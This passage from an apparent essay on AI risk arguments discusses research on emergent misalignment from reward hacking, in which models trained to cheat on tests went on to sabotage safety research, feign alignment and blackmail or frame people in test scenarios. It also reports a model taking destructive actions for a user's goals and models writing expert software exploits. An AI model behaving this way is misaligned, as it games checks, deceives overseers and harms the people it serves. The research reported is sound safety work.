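Mythos Preview fits the claim that users direct these models, since Carlini and colleagues say that it finds and exploits flaws "when directed by a user to do so". But the request that started a search was little more than an instruction to find a flaw in a program, and it included no example of how to find one. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning. The model supplied the expertise to reach a goal the user had set, so the danger is misuse, which Lu and colleagues put outside their argument. Their examples of misuse were fake news and phishing, which are considerably less serious than expert-level attacks on software.

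### Misalignment that spreads from reward hacking

Training can also change what a model tends to do. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the developer intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that learning to reward hack can lead to other misbehavior. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

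This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behavior on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by training GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of the answers called for eradicating humanity.

Jose and Stastny repeated the reward-hacking result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that only cheating would pass, and included hints about how to cheat in the prompt. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. They averaged ten measures into one score, where a higher score means more misalignment.

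They also tried two ways to stop the spread. One was to state in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case, which is known as inoculation prompting. The other was to train the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests.

| Training | Does the model learn to cheat? | Misalignment afterwards |
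|---|---|---|
| Problems where cheating does not work | No | No comparable rise |
| Problems where cheating works | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 in different runs |
| The same, with a prompt that permits cheating | Yes | Close to that of models that never cheated |
| The same, after the synthetic documents | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs |

The effect of the prompt fits the in-context-learning account well. Training rewarded the same behavior in both cases, but the context changed what else the model learned. The account's claim that context determines which patterns a model uses may therefore apply during training as well as afterwards.

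The synthetic documents are a problem for the claim that training is predictable, because the developer in this experiment chose them carefully, checked the result and still got the opposite of what was intended. When questioned, the models spoke favorably of reward hacking and held to this view under challenge, so the intervention seemed to have worked. But after reinforcement learning they scored as more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Some of this misalignment was present before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out. They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behavior.

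The effect may be smaller in ordinary training than these experiments suggest. Jose and Stastny designed their problems so that cheating was the only way to earn a reward, and they used only a few artificial scenarios. They report that another team, which also reproduced the reward-hacking setup, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces misalignment from narrow training on examples but finds it sensitive to minor features of the data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to correct the models at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. Such sensitivity may make the effect less common in practice, but it also makes the effect harder to predict.

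### Whether related training makes the spread predictable

Defenders of the account could reply that a model trained to cheat is extending a pattern of cheating, and that its earlier training text already contained many stories in which cheats do other bad things. On this view, training the model to cheat makes it more likely to write in a way it already could, rather than giving it a new ability.

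Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, provide some evidence for this reply. Before training a model on a harmful dataset, they averaged its activations for the dataset's prompts and measured how far other prompts were from that average. After training, prompts closer to the average drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models without the harmful training.

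This finding shows where misalignment is likely to appear, but not whether a dataset will cause it. Li and colleagues' main measure uses only the training prompts, so a dataset with the same prompts but good answers would produce the same distances. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained models on such matched data and found almost no misalignment. A developer using the distances would still need to know whether the answers were harmful in a way that spreads to other prompts. The correlation may also overstate how well the method works, because Li and colleagues grouped similar prompts together and reported the result from the best-performing layer of the network.

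The type of misbehavior is harder still to predict. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 harmful datasets, and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They write that the reason narrow training has such broad effects is disputed, and that rival explanations make competing predictions.

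So the reply explains the spread better than it predicts it. Li and colleagues call the effect "predictable and data-dependent", but they also note that Betley's team found it by accident. The safety argument depends on developers knowing about such effects before they train or release a model. Research like this may eventually make that possible, but the account did not predict this effect in advance.

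### Ability and agency

None of this shows that a model has goals of its own. Ability is what a system can do when given a task, while the kind of agency that worries people means pursuing aims that nobody gave it. A conventional planning program can solve very hard problems and has no aims beyond them. Proving a famous conjecture would likewise show ability, but it would be poor evidence of agency.

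Bonial and colleagues argue that in-context learning can never give a model agency, because the user's examples limit what the model does. They also say that studies of deception in language models use prompts to simulate intent. The author who took part in the 2023 discussion similarly attributed a model's reported deception of its users under pressure to careful prompting. The reader who had raised the objections agreed that models would not "wake up on their own" and that people would have to do something to cause it.

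Reinforcement learning has since weakened the argument about examples. A reasoning model can work for a long time from a single instruction, without any examples from the user. The user still sets the goal but no longer determines the steps, some of which may be harmful. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals". Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. This failure of control does not require the model to have any goal beyond the user's.

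The reward-hacking results come closer to showing agency, since the models acted against people in ways no user had requested. But the scenarios supplied a motive and an opportunity, and a model that was only continuing the story of a dishonest assistant might write the same thing. Better evidence of agency would be a model that pursued the same unassigned aim across many unrelated tasks, including tasks whose prompts did not suggest that aim, and did its assigned work worse as a result.
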